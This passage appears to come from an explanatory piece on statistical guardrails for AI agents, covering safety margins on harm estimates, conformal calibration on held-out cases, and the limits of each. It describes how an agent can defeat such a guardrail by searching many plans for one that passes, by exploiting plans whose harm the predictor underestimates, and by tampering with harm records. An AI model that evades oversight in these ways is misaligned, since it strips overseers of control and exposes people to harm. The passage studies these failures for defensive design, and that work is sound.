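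Adding two standard deviations to every estimate cuts the chance that any of the 1,000 plans passes to about 0.3%. It also makes the guardrail refuse half of all plans with a true harm probability of 0.01, compared with about 2% before. If the agent can try a million plans, its chance of getting one through is back up to 97%. Even this calculation overstates the guardrail's protection, because it treats the errors as random. An agent that finds a kind of plan whose harm the predictor consistently underestimates can use it every time, and a larger multiplier won't help if the predictor's uncertainty estimate is also low for those plans.

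The agent might also tamper with the records from which the predictor learns. As long as the records are accurate, a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the system *records* harm fit the data equally well. If the agent corrupts the records, later data favour the second theory, which is wrong. The 2024 paper offers a partial answer. With a small enough $\alpha$, the second rule is likely to keep both theories on its list until the records first become inaccurate. If the correct theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

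### Calibrating on held-out cases

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past outcomes without assuming that the predictor's model is right. For a guardrail, an engineer collects proposed actions that played no part in training and whose outcomes are known. Raising the threshold lets more of them through, including some harmful ones. If there are $n$ cases and the guardrail would have approved $m$ harmful ones, the engineer may use any threshold fixed by the rule

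$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

taking the highest threshold that satisfies it. The probability that the next proposed action is both approved and harmful is then at most $\varepsilon$. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the threshold can rise as long as the guardrail would have approved no more than nine harmful actions.

With this method, the true theory doesn't have to be on a list. If actions like D are common among the held-out cases, the harms they cause push the threshold down, even though every model predicts that they are safe. The method also corrects for estimates that are too low by a constant factor, because only their order matters.

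The guarantee is an average over all proposed actions, so it can hold even when a small group of them is dangerous. If 5% of actions are of an unfamiliar kind and the guardrail approves them all, 20% of them could cause harm without breaking an overall limit of 1%. A limit of one in a million also requires at least 999,999 held-out cases, even if none of the approved ones was harmful. If the harm is catastrophic, engineers can't collect those outcomes by trial and error, and simulated outcomes are only as accurate as the simulator.

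The method also assumes that the new and held-out cases were equally likely to appear in any order. An agent that searches for approval breaks this assumption. In the example above, only 0.6% of harmful plans would pass when tested individually, but the agent nearly always finds one that passes. The engineer can account for this selection by calibrating on the plans that the agent chooses after its search. But the threshold has to stay fixed while the agent is in use, and if the agent learns from refusals or searches longer than before, the engineer has to collect new outcomes and calibrate again.
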